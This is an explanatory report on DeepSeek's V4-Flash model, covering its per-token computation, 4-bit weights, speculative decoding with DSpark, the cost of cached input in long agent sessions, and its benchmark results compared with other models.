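The table gives a rough count, based on the published dimensions, of the arithmetic for one new token at three lengths of earlier text. The counts are in billions of steps, each a multiplication and an addition. The last row gives the number of steps attention would take if every layer read an entry for every earlier token, with the same 64 attention heads and 512 numbers per entry.

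| Work for one new token | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Indexer scores | 0.4 | 4.3 | 43 |
| Reading the entries | 1.2 | 2.1 | 11.3 |
| Reading every earlier token instead | 28 | 282 | 2,818 |

For short texts, nearly all of the computation comes from the active parameters, so the mixture of experts matters most. At a million tokens, the indexer accounts for the largest share because it still has to score all 250,000 entries in each CSA layer. It uses 4-bit numbers, so each of its operations takes less time than the model's other operations on chips that support the format. Even without that advantage, total computation per token grows less than fivefold for a text a hundred times as long.

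DeepSeek estimates in its technical report that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Flash needs 10 percent of V3.2's computation per token and 7 percent of its KV cache. The cache figure is plausible. It implies about 49 GB for V3.2, a little over half of what vLLM calculated for such a model in 16 bits, so DeepSeek probably assumed that V3.2 would store most of its cache in 8 bits.

The 10 percent figure applies only to extremely long texts. In a short conversation, attention takes little computation in either model, so the ratio should approach 35 percent, the ratio of their active parameters (13 billion to 37 billion). Even the documents in AA-LCR, the long-text test in the Intelligence Index, are only a tenth as long as the texts in DeepSeek's comparison.

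The comparison also can't explain the price gap with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the designs, so outsiders cannot tell how much computation these models need per token.

LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) reports outside tests of how V4's speed changes as texts get longer, run with SGLang, another open-source program for running models. On Nvidia's H200 chips, V4 wrote 266 tokens per second with 4,000 tokens of earlier text and 240 with 900,000, a drop of just under 10 percent. The model on these chips was apparently V4-Flash, since LMSYS used that pairing in its other test that day. The drop was also just under 10 percent on newer B200 chips, which LMSYS used to run V4-Pro in the other test.

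This seems better than the number of arithmetic steps would suggest, probably because a chip serving one user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and has spare computing power. It has to fetch several gigabytes of weights for each new token. With a million tokens of context, the parts of the cache that V4-Flash reads add only about 0.4 GB.

The test confirms that long texts barely slow the model down for a single user. It doesn't measure how many users can share a server, which matters more for the cost.

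### Four-bit weights

Models commonly store each weight in 16 or 8 bits, but DeepSeek stores the weights of the routed experts in 4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each block of 32 weights shares a scale factor that stretches or shrinks those values to fit the block.

Rounding a finished model's weights this coarsely can make the model worse, so DeepSeek also rounded them during post-training. It kept a precise 32-bit master copy of the weights, computed the model's output with the rounded ones, and then corrected the master copy. This taught the model to work with the coarse weights that customers would later use.

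The routed experts have about 277 billion parameters, which take up roughly 139 GB at 4 bits each and would take up 277 GB at 8 bits. The 167 GB download that Willison described is consistent with this, since it has 304 billion parameters, including the add-on for drafting tokens, and so averages about 4.4 bits per parameter.

Smaller weights also take less time to fetch, which makes the model faster when memory access limits its speed. They don't speed up the arithmetic, because current chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, according to the technical report. It says future chips could in theory be a third more efficient at multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers.

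### Sending data while computing

A large supplier spreads the experts over many chips, so a token often has to travel to another chip to reach one of its six experts. Each layer then has four stages: sending tokens to their experts, two rounds of multiplication, and sending the results back. If the stages run one after another, the processors sit idle while the data travels.

DeepSeek wrote a program, MegaMoE, that divides the experts into small groups, or waves. The chips start computing each wave as soon as its tokens arrive. Meanwhile, the tokens for the next wave are on their way and the results of the previous wave are going back. Within a layer, the transfers take less total time than the computation, so almost all of the transfer time can overlap with it.

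This works only if the connections between chips are fast enough. DeepSeek derives the required speed from the size of the experts. If *h* is the length of a token's list of numbers and *d* is the inner width of an expert, sending one token to one expert and back takes 3*h* bytes, and the expert performs 6*hd* operations on it, or 2*d* operations per byte. In V4-Flash, *d* is 2,048, so a connection that carries one gigabyte per second can keep up with about 4.1 trillion operations per second. A chip that performed 2,000 trillion operations per second would need a connection of roughly 490 gigabytes per second, and a faster connection would not help further.

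In DeepSeek's tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the method was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives that did not combine the stages this way. It was up to 1.96 times as fast for work where quick responses matter most. DeepSeek measured these speeds itself and chose the alternatives. DeepSeek published the version for Nvidia chips, and LMSYS built it into SGLang but did not report its effect separately.

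### Drafting several tokens at once

Language models normally write one token at a time, and every token requires a full pass through the model. Speculative decoding reduces the number of passes by having a small, fast model draft the next few tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. If the main model accepts the first three tokens but rejects the fourth, it replaces the fourth with its own choice and discards the rest of the draft.

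The rule for accepting tokens does not change the quality of the text. If the drafter gave a token probability *p* and the main model gives it probability *q*, the main model accepts it with probability min(1, *q* ÷ *p*). It always accepts the token if *q* is at least as high as *p*, and sometimes rejects it if *q* is lower. This rule and the method for picking replacements together give every possible continuation exactly the probability it would have without a drafter.

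Suppose the drafter proposes five tokens, and each has an 80 percent chance of acceptance if all the earlier ones are accepted. One pass of the main model then yields 3.7 tokens on average, including the one it adds itself. But the fifth proposed token is accepted only about a third of the time, and when it is rejected, the main model's work on it is wasted.

Speculative decoding makes the chips do more arithmetic per token, unlike the rest of the design. It helps when the chips have spare computing power and are waiting for data from memory, because they can produce several tokens each time they fetch the weights. When many customers share a chip, it has less computing power to spare, and checking unlikely tokens takes capacity from other requests.

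The V4-Flash-0731 download includes a drafting add-on that DeepSeek calls DSpark, which Cheng and colleagues designed to address both poor drafts and wasted checks. Its main part has three layers and drafts up to five tokens at once. This is quick, but it guesses each position separately, so the guesses can combine into nonsense. If both "of course" and "no problem" would fit, for example, it might produce "of problem". A very small additional part therefore adjusts each guess to the token chosen just before it.

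DSpark also estimates the chance that each draft token will be accepted. A scheduler uses these estimates and the current load on the chips to decide how many tokens to check for each request. With fewer than about 200 simultaneous requests, V4-Flash checks four to six tokens per request, and it checks fewer as the load rises.

Cheng and colleagues compared DSpark with DeepSeek's previous drafter, which proposed only one token at a time, using real customers' requests to the V4-Flash preview. When each user had to receive at least 80 tokens per second, servers using DSpark produced 51 percent more text in total. If other costs stayed the same, this would reduce the hardware cost of each output token by about a third. When total output was equal, users received their text 60 to 85 percent faster with DSpark.

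At a guaranteed speed of 120 tokens per second, total output was 661 percent higher. According to the paper, this figure should not be taken as typical, because the old drafter could serve almost no one at that speed. The paper also reports that drafting wastes computation when a text is hard to predict.

Outside tests support the general result. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) ran V4-Flash on H200 chips with 1 to 256 simultaneous requests, and DSpark outperformed both the older drafting method and no drafting across that range. LMSYS did not try to reproduce the exact percentages. Its main test used school mathematics problems, which suit a drafter well. In a separate test with mixed requests, the scheduler submitted an average of 5.2 tokens per check for such problems and 2.9 for poetry.

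In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-DSpark*, Price, an independent developer, reports that V4-Flash generated text only 15 to 25 percent faster with DSpark than with the older drafter when serving a single user on two to four workstation cards. This doesn't necessarily contradict DeepSeek's figure of 60 to 85 percent, because DeepSeek measured a busy service on other hardware.

vLLM (2026) tested the scheduler on the official V4-Pro with drafts of seven tokens. The first token survived more than 70 percent of the time and the last less than 10 percent, which shows why a fixed draft length wastes work. With the scheduler deciding how much to check, drafting remained worthwhile even at 256 simultaneous requests.

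DeepSeek introduced DSpark in its own service two weeks after the April preview. Its customers had been using it for almost three months by 31 July, so it was not a new saving in the official version.

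## Cached input and the cost of long agent sessions

An agent that takes 50 steps to fix a bug sends the model much of the same text 50 times. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each time the harness, the software that runs the agent and its tools, has to assemble a prompt containing the instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request, and the record of earlier steps and their results. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts models, says a coding agent often adds only a few lines from one call to the next.

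Most of an agent's calls to the model follow a tool result and include no new user message. For *CacheWise*, Tiwari, Chugh and colleagues (2026) recorded researchers' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At the median, tool results triggered 20 times as many calls as user messages did.

If the first prompt has *s* tokens and each of the following calls adds *g* tokens, then *N* calls send this much input:

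total input = N × s + g × N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

The last term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so an agent that makes twice as many calls may send almost four times as much text. The amount of new text, *s* + *g* × (*N* − 1) tokens, at most doubles.

### Processing the text only once

A supplier can save a prompt's KV cache and load it when a later prompt begins with the same text. The model then processes only the rest of the later prompt. The match has to start at the first token because each token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it. If one word changes, the supplier can reuse the cache only up to that word.

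DeepSeek has stored these caches on disk since August 2024. DeepSeek (2024) believed it was the first large supplier to do so extensively. It reported that the wait for the first word of the answer fell from 13 seconds to half a second for a 128,000-token prompt that was mostly repeated.

Disks are slower than memory but much cheaper. Memory can hold only a small proportion of the caches that long agent sessions produce, according to *DualPath* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026), a paper from DeepSeek, Peking University and Tsinghua University.

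By a rough calculation, loading a cache is much faster than processing the same tokens again. V4-Flash's compressed cache for 100,000 tokens takes up about 0.35 GB, which a storage connection of 400 gigabits per second can carry in about 7 milliseconds. Reprocessing the tokens would take at least 2,600 trillion operations, or more than a second on a chip that performs 2,000 trillion per second.

Loading the cache also takes time, and with enough agents it can become the bottleneck. In DeepSeek's system, some machines process prompts and others write the output. Wu and colleagues found that the storage connections of the prompt machines were saturated while those of the output machines were mostly idle. They sent part of the cache through the idle connections, which nearly doubled the number of agent requests the system could serve in their tests. Those tests used earlier models, and V4-Flash's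 much smaller cache should ease the problem further.

### What DeepSeek keeps on disk

According to the technical report, DeepSeek writes all of V4-Flash's merged cache entries to disk. After a cache hit, it loads them up to the last complete group of 4 or 128 tokens. The model then reprocesses any leftover tokens at the end of the stored text, at most 127, because they have no merged entry yet.

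Storing every uncompressed sliding-window entry would take about eight times as much space as storing the merged entries, because each token has 43 window entries, one per layer, but accounts for only about 5.4 merged entries (21 ÷ 4 + 20 ÷ 128). However, a session that resumes needs the window entries of only the last 128 tokens before the new text.

DeepSeek handles this in one of three ways, depending on the circumstances. The table shows each one for a stored text of 100,000 tokens, using the entry size of 576 bytes. The interval of 4,096 tokens is only an example, since DeepSeek does not say which interval it uses.

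| Strategy | Window entries on disk | Tokens to process again after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Full: save the entries of every token | 2.5 GB | none for the window |
| Periodic: save the last 128 tokens' entries every 4,096 tokens | 0.08 GB | up to 4,095 |
| None: save no window entries | 0 | 5,504 |

Full storage avoids recomputing the window, but it writes gigabytes of data and reads back only about 3 MB per cache hit. The technical report calls this inefficient for solid-state disks because nearly all the data written is never read.

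With periodic storage, DeepSeek loads the last saved window and processes the tokens after it. Saving more often takes more space but leaves fewer tokens to recompute.

If no window entries are stored, the model has to rebuild them layer by layer. An entry in the top layer depends on the previous 128 tokens in the layer below, each of which depends on 128 tokens in the layer below that, and so on. Processing the last 128 × 43 = 5,504 tokens, together with the merged entries from disk, is enough to restore the window. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, this still avoids more than 94 percent of the work. But if the agent has added only 2,000 tokens, the model processes about 7,500 tokens instead of 2,000, and for a prompt shorter than 5,504 tokens the cache saves nothing.

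DeepSeek does not disclose which strategy its public service uses, but the rules in its customer guide, *Context Caching*, resemble periodic storage with extra save points. The service saves a reusable prefix at the end of each user input, at the end of each model output, and at fixed intervals in long texts. A later request gets a cache hit only if it contains one of these prefixes in full.

This kind of caching suits agents, because each call continues from the point where the last one ended. It works less well for separate questions about one document. In the guide's example, a customer sends a financial report three times, each time with a different question. The second request misses the cache, although it begins with the same report, because the saved prefix also includes the first question. The service then saves the part that the two requests share, so the third request hits the cache.

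### The discount on cache hits

When V4-Flash was released, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million tokens for new input and $0.28 for output. A 98 percent discount on cache hits lowered the price of cached input to $0.0028 per million tokens. Some price tables, including the one on Artificial Analysis' model page, round this to $0.003.

DeepSeek discounted cached input by 90 percent when it introduced disk caching in 2024. On 27 April 2026, three days after the V4 preview came out, the company cut its cache-hit prices to a tenth of what they had been, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026). If V4-Flash received the full cut, its cache hits cost $0.028 during those three days, a discount of only 80 percent.

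Mistral charges 10 percent of the normal input price for cached tokens, according to its *Prompt caching*. This 90 percent discount is usual among suppliers. Anthropic offers the same discount as standard but charges 25 percent extra for writing text to the cache, according to Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*. DeepSeek has no such surcharge.

The difference has since narrowed. OpenAI now advertises discounts of up to 95 percent, and Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5, at $0.25 for cache hits and $10 for new input, a 97.5 percent discount. In August, DeepSeek raised its price for cache hits to $0.007 or $0.014, depending on the hour, according to its *Models & Pricing*.

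### A session of 50 calls

Suppose an agent makes 50 calls. Its prompt starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per call, and the model writes 1,000 tokens each time. The last prompt has 118,000 tokens and the average prompt has 69,000, so the agent sends 50 × 69,000 = 3,450,000 tokens of input.

Of these input tokens, 118,000 are new. The first call adds 20,000 and each of the 49 later calls adds 2,000. The other 3,332,000 are repeated, and in the best case all of them are cache hits. The 50 calls produce 1,000 output tokens each, or 50,000 in total. The table shows the cost in cents at V4-Flash's release prices, with three discounts for the repeated input.

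| Kind of token | Number | 98% discount | 90% discount | No caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 118,000 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Repeated input | 3,332,000 | 0.93 | 4.66 | 46.65 |
| Output | 50,000 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Total | | 4.0 | 7.7 | 49.7 |

Most of the saving comes from caching itself, which cuts the cost from 50 cents to 8 even at the ordinary discount. DeepSeek's deeper discount saves less than 4 cents more, but that halves the remaining cost.

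The larger discount matters more in longer sessions. If the agent continued the same way for 100 calls, the session would cost 9 cents with a 98 percent discount, 22 cents with a 90 percent discount and $1.69 without caching.

The session could cost a little less than 4 cents. The 2,000 tokens added at each call probably include the 1,000 the model has just written, and DeepSeek saves a prefix at the end of each output. If those 1,000 tokens also count as cache hits, the session costs 3.3 cents.

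### Hit rates in practice

In the example, 96.6 percent of the input is repeated, which is close to measurements of real coding agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for everyday work. The suppliers' caches provided 95.7 percent of all input tokens. The rate was 97.5 percent for calls that followed a tool's result and 84.4 percent for calls that followed a user's message, since people often take longer to respond than tools.

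Wu and colleagues report an even higher rate for coding tasks in DeepSeek's own research. The average session had 157 rounds and an average context of 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new in each round. That implies a hit rate of 98.7 percent. This is the share that the cache could provide, so it is weak evidence of how often paying customers get a hit.

TraceLab's token counts allow the same calculation for real work. Its developers' agents read 52.56 billion tokens from the cache, sent 2.34 billion uncached tokens, and wrote 187 million. At V4-Flash's release prices, these tokens would cost about $530 with the 98 percent cache discount, $1,120 with a 90 percent discount, and $7,740 without caching. The amounts are only illustrative, because V4-Flash would have taken different steps and split the text into different tokens, but the bill is again roughly half as large with the 98 percent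 discount as with the 90 percent one.

DeepSeek's discount also changes what makes up the bill. At the prices Zhu and colleagues used, mostly with a 90 percent discount, reading from the cache made up 59.5 percent of the cost. With DeepSeek's discount it would make up 28 percent, and input that missed the cache would make up 62 percent. Most of those misses were avoidable, because only 19 percent of the tokens were new. The supplier had processed the rest before but no longer had them in its cache. If it had kept everything, the $530 would have fallen to about $270. Avoiding misses can therefore save a DeepSeek customer as much as the step from a 90 to a 98 percent discount.

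### When the saving disappears

A small change at the beginning of the prompt loses the whole discount. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with research agents on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To prevent caching in the baseline runs, the researchers started each prompt with a new random identifier. Removing it and using the best caching method for each model cut costs by 41 to 80 percent.

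Developers can make the same mistake by accident, for example by putting the current time or a session number at the top of the instructions. If the time changed with every call, the 50-call session would cost 50 cents on V4-Flash instead of 4. Lumer and colleagues recommend moving such details to the end of the instructions. Changing the list of tools during a session can also break the cache, because the tool descriptions usually come near the beginning of the prompt. Agents can also break it when they approach the model's length limit and replace a long history with a summary, although the shorter prompt makes later calls cheaper.

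Some agents have little text to reuse. In *The Storage View Of KV Cache*, Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) studied records from 15 kinds of use and calculated the share of input that a cache with unlimited space could supply. It was 74 percent for a collection of ordinary chats and 71 percent for questions about documents, but only 20 percent for a research agent that averaged 39.5 calls per task. That agent divides its work among several helpers, each with its own short history, so its calls share little text. If only 20 percent of the input in the 50-call session came from the cache, the session would cost 40 cents.

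Cache entries also expire. In the TraceLab sessions, some calls began to miss the cache after five minutes without activity, and almost every call missed after an hour. If the cache expired just before the last call of the 50-call session, the input for that call would cost 1.65 cents instead of 0.06 cents, raising the session's total cost by about 40 percent.

DeepSeek normally keeps unused cache entries for a few hours to a few days, but does not guarantee a hit within that time. Zhu and colleagues estimate that keeping unused entries for one hour instead of one minute would raise the hit rate from 85 to 99 percent, but the supplier would have to store about seven times as much data for paused sessions. This storage is more affordable when the cache is small and kept on cheap disks.

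Other companies that host V4-Flash give smaller discounts. DeepInfra has also listed the model at an input price below the $0.09 mentioned earlier. Doubleword also hosts it, and OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, lists more hosts. The table compares their prices per million tokens with DeepSeek's at release, and gives the cost of the 50-call session if all repeated input is a cache hit.

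| Supplier | New input | Cache hit | Output | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | 4.0 cents |
| DeepInfra | $0.06 | $0.015 | $0.18 | 6.6 cents |
| Doubleword | $0.09 | $0.02 | $0.18 | 8.6 cents |
| A host on OpenRouter | $0.13 | $0.028 | $0.26 | 12.2 cents |

All three hosts charge less than DeepSeek for new input and for output, yet the session costs more on each of them, and three times as much on the last. Cache hits may also be rarer on hosts other than DeepSeek. On Cloudflare, for example, a request gets a hit only if it reaches the running copy of the model that holds the cache. Some hosts have no cache for certain models. Microsoft told customers on a support page that Azure processed the full prompt every time for V4-Pro.

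The cache discount hardly matters for a short, single question. A 500-token question with a 1,000-token answer costs 0.035 cents on V4-Flash, and four fifths of that is for the answer. Even if the entire question were a cache hit, the customer would save less than a hundredth of a cent.

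## How capable the model is

V4-Flash was a mid-range model when it came out. In Artificial Analysis's tests, it was about level with the cheaper models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and clearly behind the best American models. It was far better than its preview, which had the same design and number of parameters.

Artificial Analysis published these scores on launch day, for version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index:

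| Model | Maker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 |
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 50 |
| V4-Pro preview | DeepSeek | 44 |
| V4-Flash preview | DeepSeek | 40 |

The strongest American models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 60 or more. *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), an analysis on the Yage AI blog, puts this top tier at 60 to over 70 points. The upper end looks too high, because the chart that Willison described on launch day stops at 65. Even a model at 60 was as far ahead of V4-Flash as V4-Flash was ahead of its preview. The blog therefore classes V4-Flash with the lightest models in each maker's range, two steps below the flagships.

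### Results on agent work

On GDPval-AA, the test of professional assignments, Artificial Analysis rates models with Elo, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400))

The official version of V4-Flash had a rating of 1,559, and the preview had 1,189. On the usual scale, that difference means the judges should prefer the official version's work in about 89 percent of comparisons. V4-Flash should beat GLM-5.2, rated 1,510, about 57 percent of the time and lose to Kimi K3, rated 1,687, about 68 percent of the time.

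V4-Flash scored 79 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, 17 points more than the preview. It scored only 31 percent on τ³-Bench Banking, which tests customer service at a bank, up from 23 percent. That score is too low for a bank to let the model serve customers unsupervised.

These three tests account for most of the ten-point rise. If the index is a plain weighted average, Terminal-Bench added 2.7 points (17 × 0.16) and the banking test 1.1. Five other tests together added only 1.8:

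- CritPt (research physics) rose 9 points to 17 percent.
- SciCode (scientific programming) rose 5 points to 50 percent.
- Humanity's Last Exam rose 5 points to 37 percent.
- AA-LCR (long documents) rose 3 points to 66 percent.
- GPQA Diamond (science questions) rose 1 point to 91 percent.

That leaves about 4.4 points for GDPval-AA and the factual test AA-Omniscience. Most of it probably came from GDPval-AA, which has the larger weight and the larger improvement.

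Human judges also preferred the new version. On the website Arena, developers compare the work of two models without knowing which produced which. V4-Flash entered its ranking for front-end programming, which covers the parts of a website or app that users see and click on, in seventh place, third among models with open weights. IT Home's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash正式版跑分亮相* (2026) gives its rating as 1,586, 154 points above the preview and 121 above the V4-Pro preview. A lead of 154 points corresponds to winning about 71 percent of comparisons. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives the rating as 1,577. The two figures probably differ because ratings change as votes come in.

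Arena and Vals AI, another testing company, both tested the model at its "high" reasoning setting, one step below the maximum. The model scored 64 percent on Vals AI's own index, which apparently put it 14th among 42 models.

V4-Flash reads and writes only text, so it can't do work that depends on looking at images.

### Knowledge and invented answers

V4-Flash answered 37 percent of the factual questions in AA-Omniscience correctly, the same share as the preview. According to the Yage AI blog, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 41.5 percent correctly, the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra 45.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.5 percent.

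V4-Flash also had a hallucination rate of 84 percent, which is easy to misread as the share of its answers that are false. The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

V4-Flash answered 37 percent of the test's questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 84 percent of the rest, or about 53 percent of all questions, and declined or was partly right on the remaining 10 percent. Its overall score of −16 matches the percentage it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. By that arithmetic, a model that declined every question would score higher, at zero.

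The preview scored −23 and had a hallucination rate of about 96 percent. It almost never answered "I don't know," and the new version does so only slightly more often.

Terra's hallucination rate is 85 percent, about the same as V4-Flash's. But Terra answers more questions correctly, so it gives wrong answers to only about 46 percent of all questions. According to the Yage AI blog, Gemini 3.6 Flash had the same index score as V4-Flash but a hallucination rate of only about 55 percent. V4-Flash is a poor choice for factual questions without a search tool, even among similarly ranked models.

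### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek published nine further results in its model card, the page that accompanies the weights. All of them concern agent work.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4-Flash | V4-Flash preview | V4-Pro preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs on a command line | 82.7 | 61.8 | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| NL2Repo | Whole programs from a description | 54.2 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 69.7 |
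| Cybergym | Computer security | 76.7 | 38.7 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 54.4 | 7.3 | 12.8 | 58.0 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Use of software tools | 70.3 | 49.7 | 55.9 | 76.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Very hard agent tasks | 25.2 | 15.8 | 16.5 | 25.7 |
| AutomationBench Public | Automated workflows | 25.1 | 10.8 | 12.8 | 27.2 |
| DSBench-FullStack | Complete web applications | 68.7 | 37.0 | 41.8 | 71.6 |
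| DSBench-Hard | Difficult programming problems | 59.6 | 25.8 | 31.1 | 71.7 |

V4-Flash beat the V4-Pro preview in every row, although V4-Pro uses almost four times as many parameters for each token. It also beat GLM-5.2 in all eight rows where DeepSeek reports a score for that model. GLM-5.2 is still a point ahead on the Intelligence Index, half of which comes from tests of things other than agent work.

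Claude Opus 4.8 led V4-Flash in all nine rows, by half a point on Agents' Last Exam and by two to seven points in most of the others. V4-Flash fell furthest behind on the larger and harder programming tasks, trailing by 15.5 points on NL2Repo and 12.1 on DSBench-Hard.

The table in DeepSeek's model card doesn't support the card's description of V4-Flash as "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available". The only American model in the table, Opus 4.8, was no longer Anthropic's strongest, and Artificial Analysis had already tested Claude Fable 5 in June.

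The two DSBench tests are DeepSeek's own and not public, so nobody outside the company can check those scores or see how closely the training resembled the tests.

### The harness and the effort setting

For the public programming tests, DeepSeek ran V4-Flash in the "minimal mode" of DeepSeek Harness, its own agent software, then unreleased. A team that DeepSeek set up in March was building the software, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek V4正式版来了，新能力浮出水面，性价比之王开战* (2026). DeepSeek had also tested the April models with an in-house framework, which gave the model only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

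A harness can change a score even if the model stays the same. The Yage AI blog lists formatting faults developers found in V4-Flash's tool calls. For instance, the model sometimes sends a list as quoted text or writes a file path as a web link. One harness may repair such a call, while another may return an error, which uses up one of the model's steps.

V4 models are also sensitive to how a harness returns tool results. During tool use, they keep all their earlier reasoning in context, even after a new user message. But DeepSeek warns in its technical report that they may lose that reasoning in some harnesses, which present tool results as user messages.

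CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, says that its scores on the programming test SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and that the likely reasons are differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets.

For Terminal-Bench, outside results show how much the harness could have mattered. DeepSeek and Artificial Analysis agree on the preview, at about 62 percent. For the official version, DeepSeek reports 82.7 and Artificial Analysis 79. So even if the harness explains the whole difference, it accounts for less than 4 of the 21 points that DeepSeek reports as progress. (*DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* lists 82.7 among the findings of independent evaluators, but the number is DeepSeek's.)

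A further run used a different harness, Ante, and succeeded in 368 of 445 attempts, or 82.7 percent, according to Daily News' *Independent Run Replicates DeepSeek V4 Flash's 82.7% Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The standard error is 1.8 points, so the exact match with the original score is partly luck. Daily News is a minor source, but its result agrees with the others.

The DeepSWE score has less outside support. In this test, an agent works on a programming task without internet access, and a hand-written program then checks whether the finished software behaves as it should. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, every model on the public leaderboard runs in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, and gets four attempts at the full set of tasks. V4-Flash was not on that leaderboard on 1 August, so there was no score there to compare directly with DeepSeek's 54.4.

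Together AI, a company that hosts models, ran its own comparison of GPT-5.6 Luna and V4-Flash with 900 attempts. Luna's first-attempt success rate was 14 percentage points higher, according to AINauten's *DeepSeek-V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE*. The two models are one point apart on the Intelligence Index, but the larger gap matters for anyone choosing a model for programming.

DeepSeek has since released a developer preview of its harness as open source, according to TechNode, which makes its tests easier to repeat.

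DeepSeek also ran these tests at maximum reasoning effort. In the April models, this setting adds an instruction to the prompt to take no shortcuts and to write out every alternative considered. The model card has no scores for the low and high settings, so it doesn't show how much ability a customer gives up by choosing one of them to save time or money.

Two weeks later, the gap between DeepSeek's scores and outside ones was wider for the official V4-Pro. Huxiu's *DeepSeek V4 Pro正式版“V5”，但鹈鹕测试翻车了* (2026) reports outside scores far below DeepSeek's for that model, and argues that V4-Flash's high scores also depended on both the model and its harness. This is a fair description of DeepSeek's programming results, but it applies much less to the Intelligence Index, because Artificial Analysis ran those tests itself.

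### How DeepSeek trains its models after the initial training

DeepSeek's technical report describes the post-training of the April models, which had two stages.

DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, programming or agent work. Each specialist starts from the same base model and learns from good examples in its field. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

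Each attempt at a task is scored relative to the other attempts. A specialist might try to fix the same bug eight times. If two attempts pass the tests, training makes the choices in those two more likely and the choices in the other six less likely. For work that tests can't score, such as a piece of writing, the model itself judges the attempts against a list of criteria, and DeepSeek also trains it to judge well.

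Agent work needs somewhere to run commands and open files, so DeepSeek built a system of isolated computer environments. One cluster can run hundreds of thousands of them at once. The system logs every command, so an interrupted attempt can resume without repeating earlier actions.

DeepSeek then merges the specialists, more than ten of them, into one model through on-policy distillation. The merged model, or student, writes its own response to a task. At each token, training compares the probabilities that the student gave to every possible next token with those of the specialists, and reduces the difference:

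L = Σᵢ wᵢ × Σₓ p(x) × ln(p(x) ÷ qᵢ(x))

Training makes *L* as small as possible. Here *x* is a possible next token, *p(x)* is the probability the student gives it, *qᵢ(x)* is the probability specialist *i* gives it, and *wᵢ* is that specialist's weight.

Suppose an agent has just edited a file and can either run the tests or declare the job finished. The student assigns each option a probability of 50 percent, while the programming specialist assigns 90 percent to running the tests. The inner sum is then 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.51. If training moves the student's probabilities to 80 percent for running the tests and 20 percent for finishing, the sum falls to about 0.04.

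This gives the student a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give only one score at the end of a long task. Because the student writes the text itself, the corrections cover the situations its own mistakes lead to. Training it only to copy the specialists' finished work would rarely cover those situations.

DeepSeek has not said how much of this it repeated in July. Caixin reports that the company attributes the whole gain to the new round of post-training, but DeepSeek has not disclosed what data it used or how recent the model's knowledge is. Nvidia's page for the model also lists the data collection and labelling methods as undisclosed. DeepSeek probably used specialists and distillation again, with more or better agent tasks.

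### Why the scores rose so much

Better training for agent work is the most likely main cause. The preview already had much of the ability that such training builds on. Before any post-training, V4-Flash scored 56.8 on the programming test BigCodeBench, close to V4-Pro's 59.2. It was much further behind on SimpleQA Verified, a test of simple facts, where it scored 30.1 against V4-Pro's 55.2. After the new round of training, its share of correct answers on AA-Omniscience stayed at 37 percent, which Artificial Analysis considers consistent with an unchanged model size.

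Modest improvements at each step can also produce a large jump in an agent's score. Suppose a job takes 30 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 91.6 percent of the time finishes about 7 percent of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes about 55 percent. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the example exaggerates the effect, but it helps explain how the DeepSWE score could rise from 7.3 to 54.4.

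Longer deliberation can't explain the gain on the Intelligence Index, since the official version wrote 12 percent fewer tokens there than the preview did.

The Yage AI blog suspects that DeepSeek tuned the model to the tests. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, published the tasks and the checking method on GitHub, so any developer could train on similar problems or adjust a harness to suit them. The model's largest gain in DeepSeek's table, 47 points, was on DeepSWE. The official V4-Pro improved by a similar amount on it two weeks later, from 12.8 to 62.7 by DeepSeek's count.

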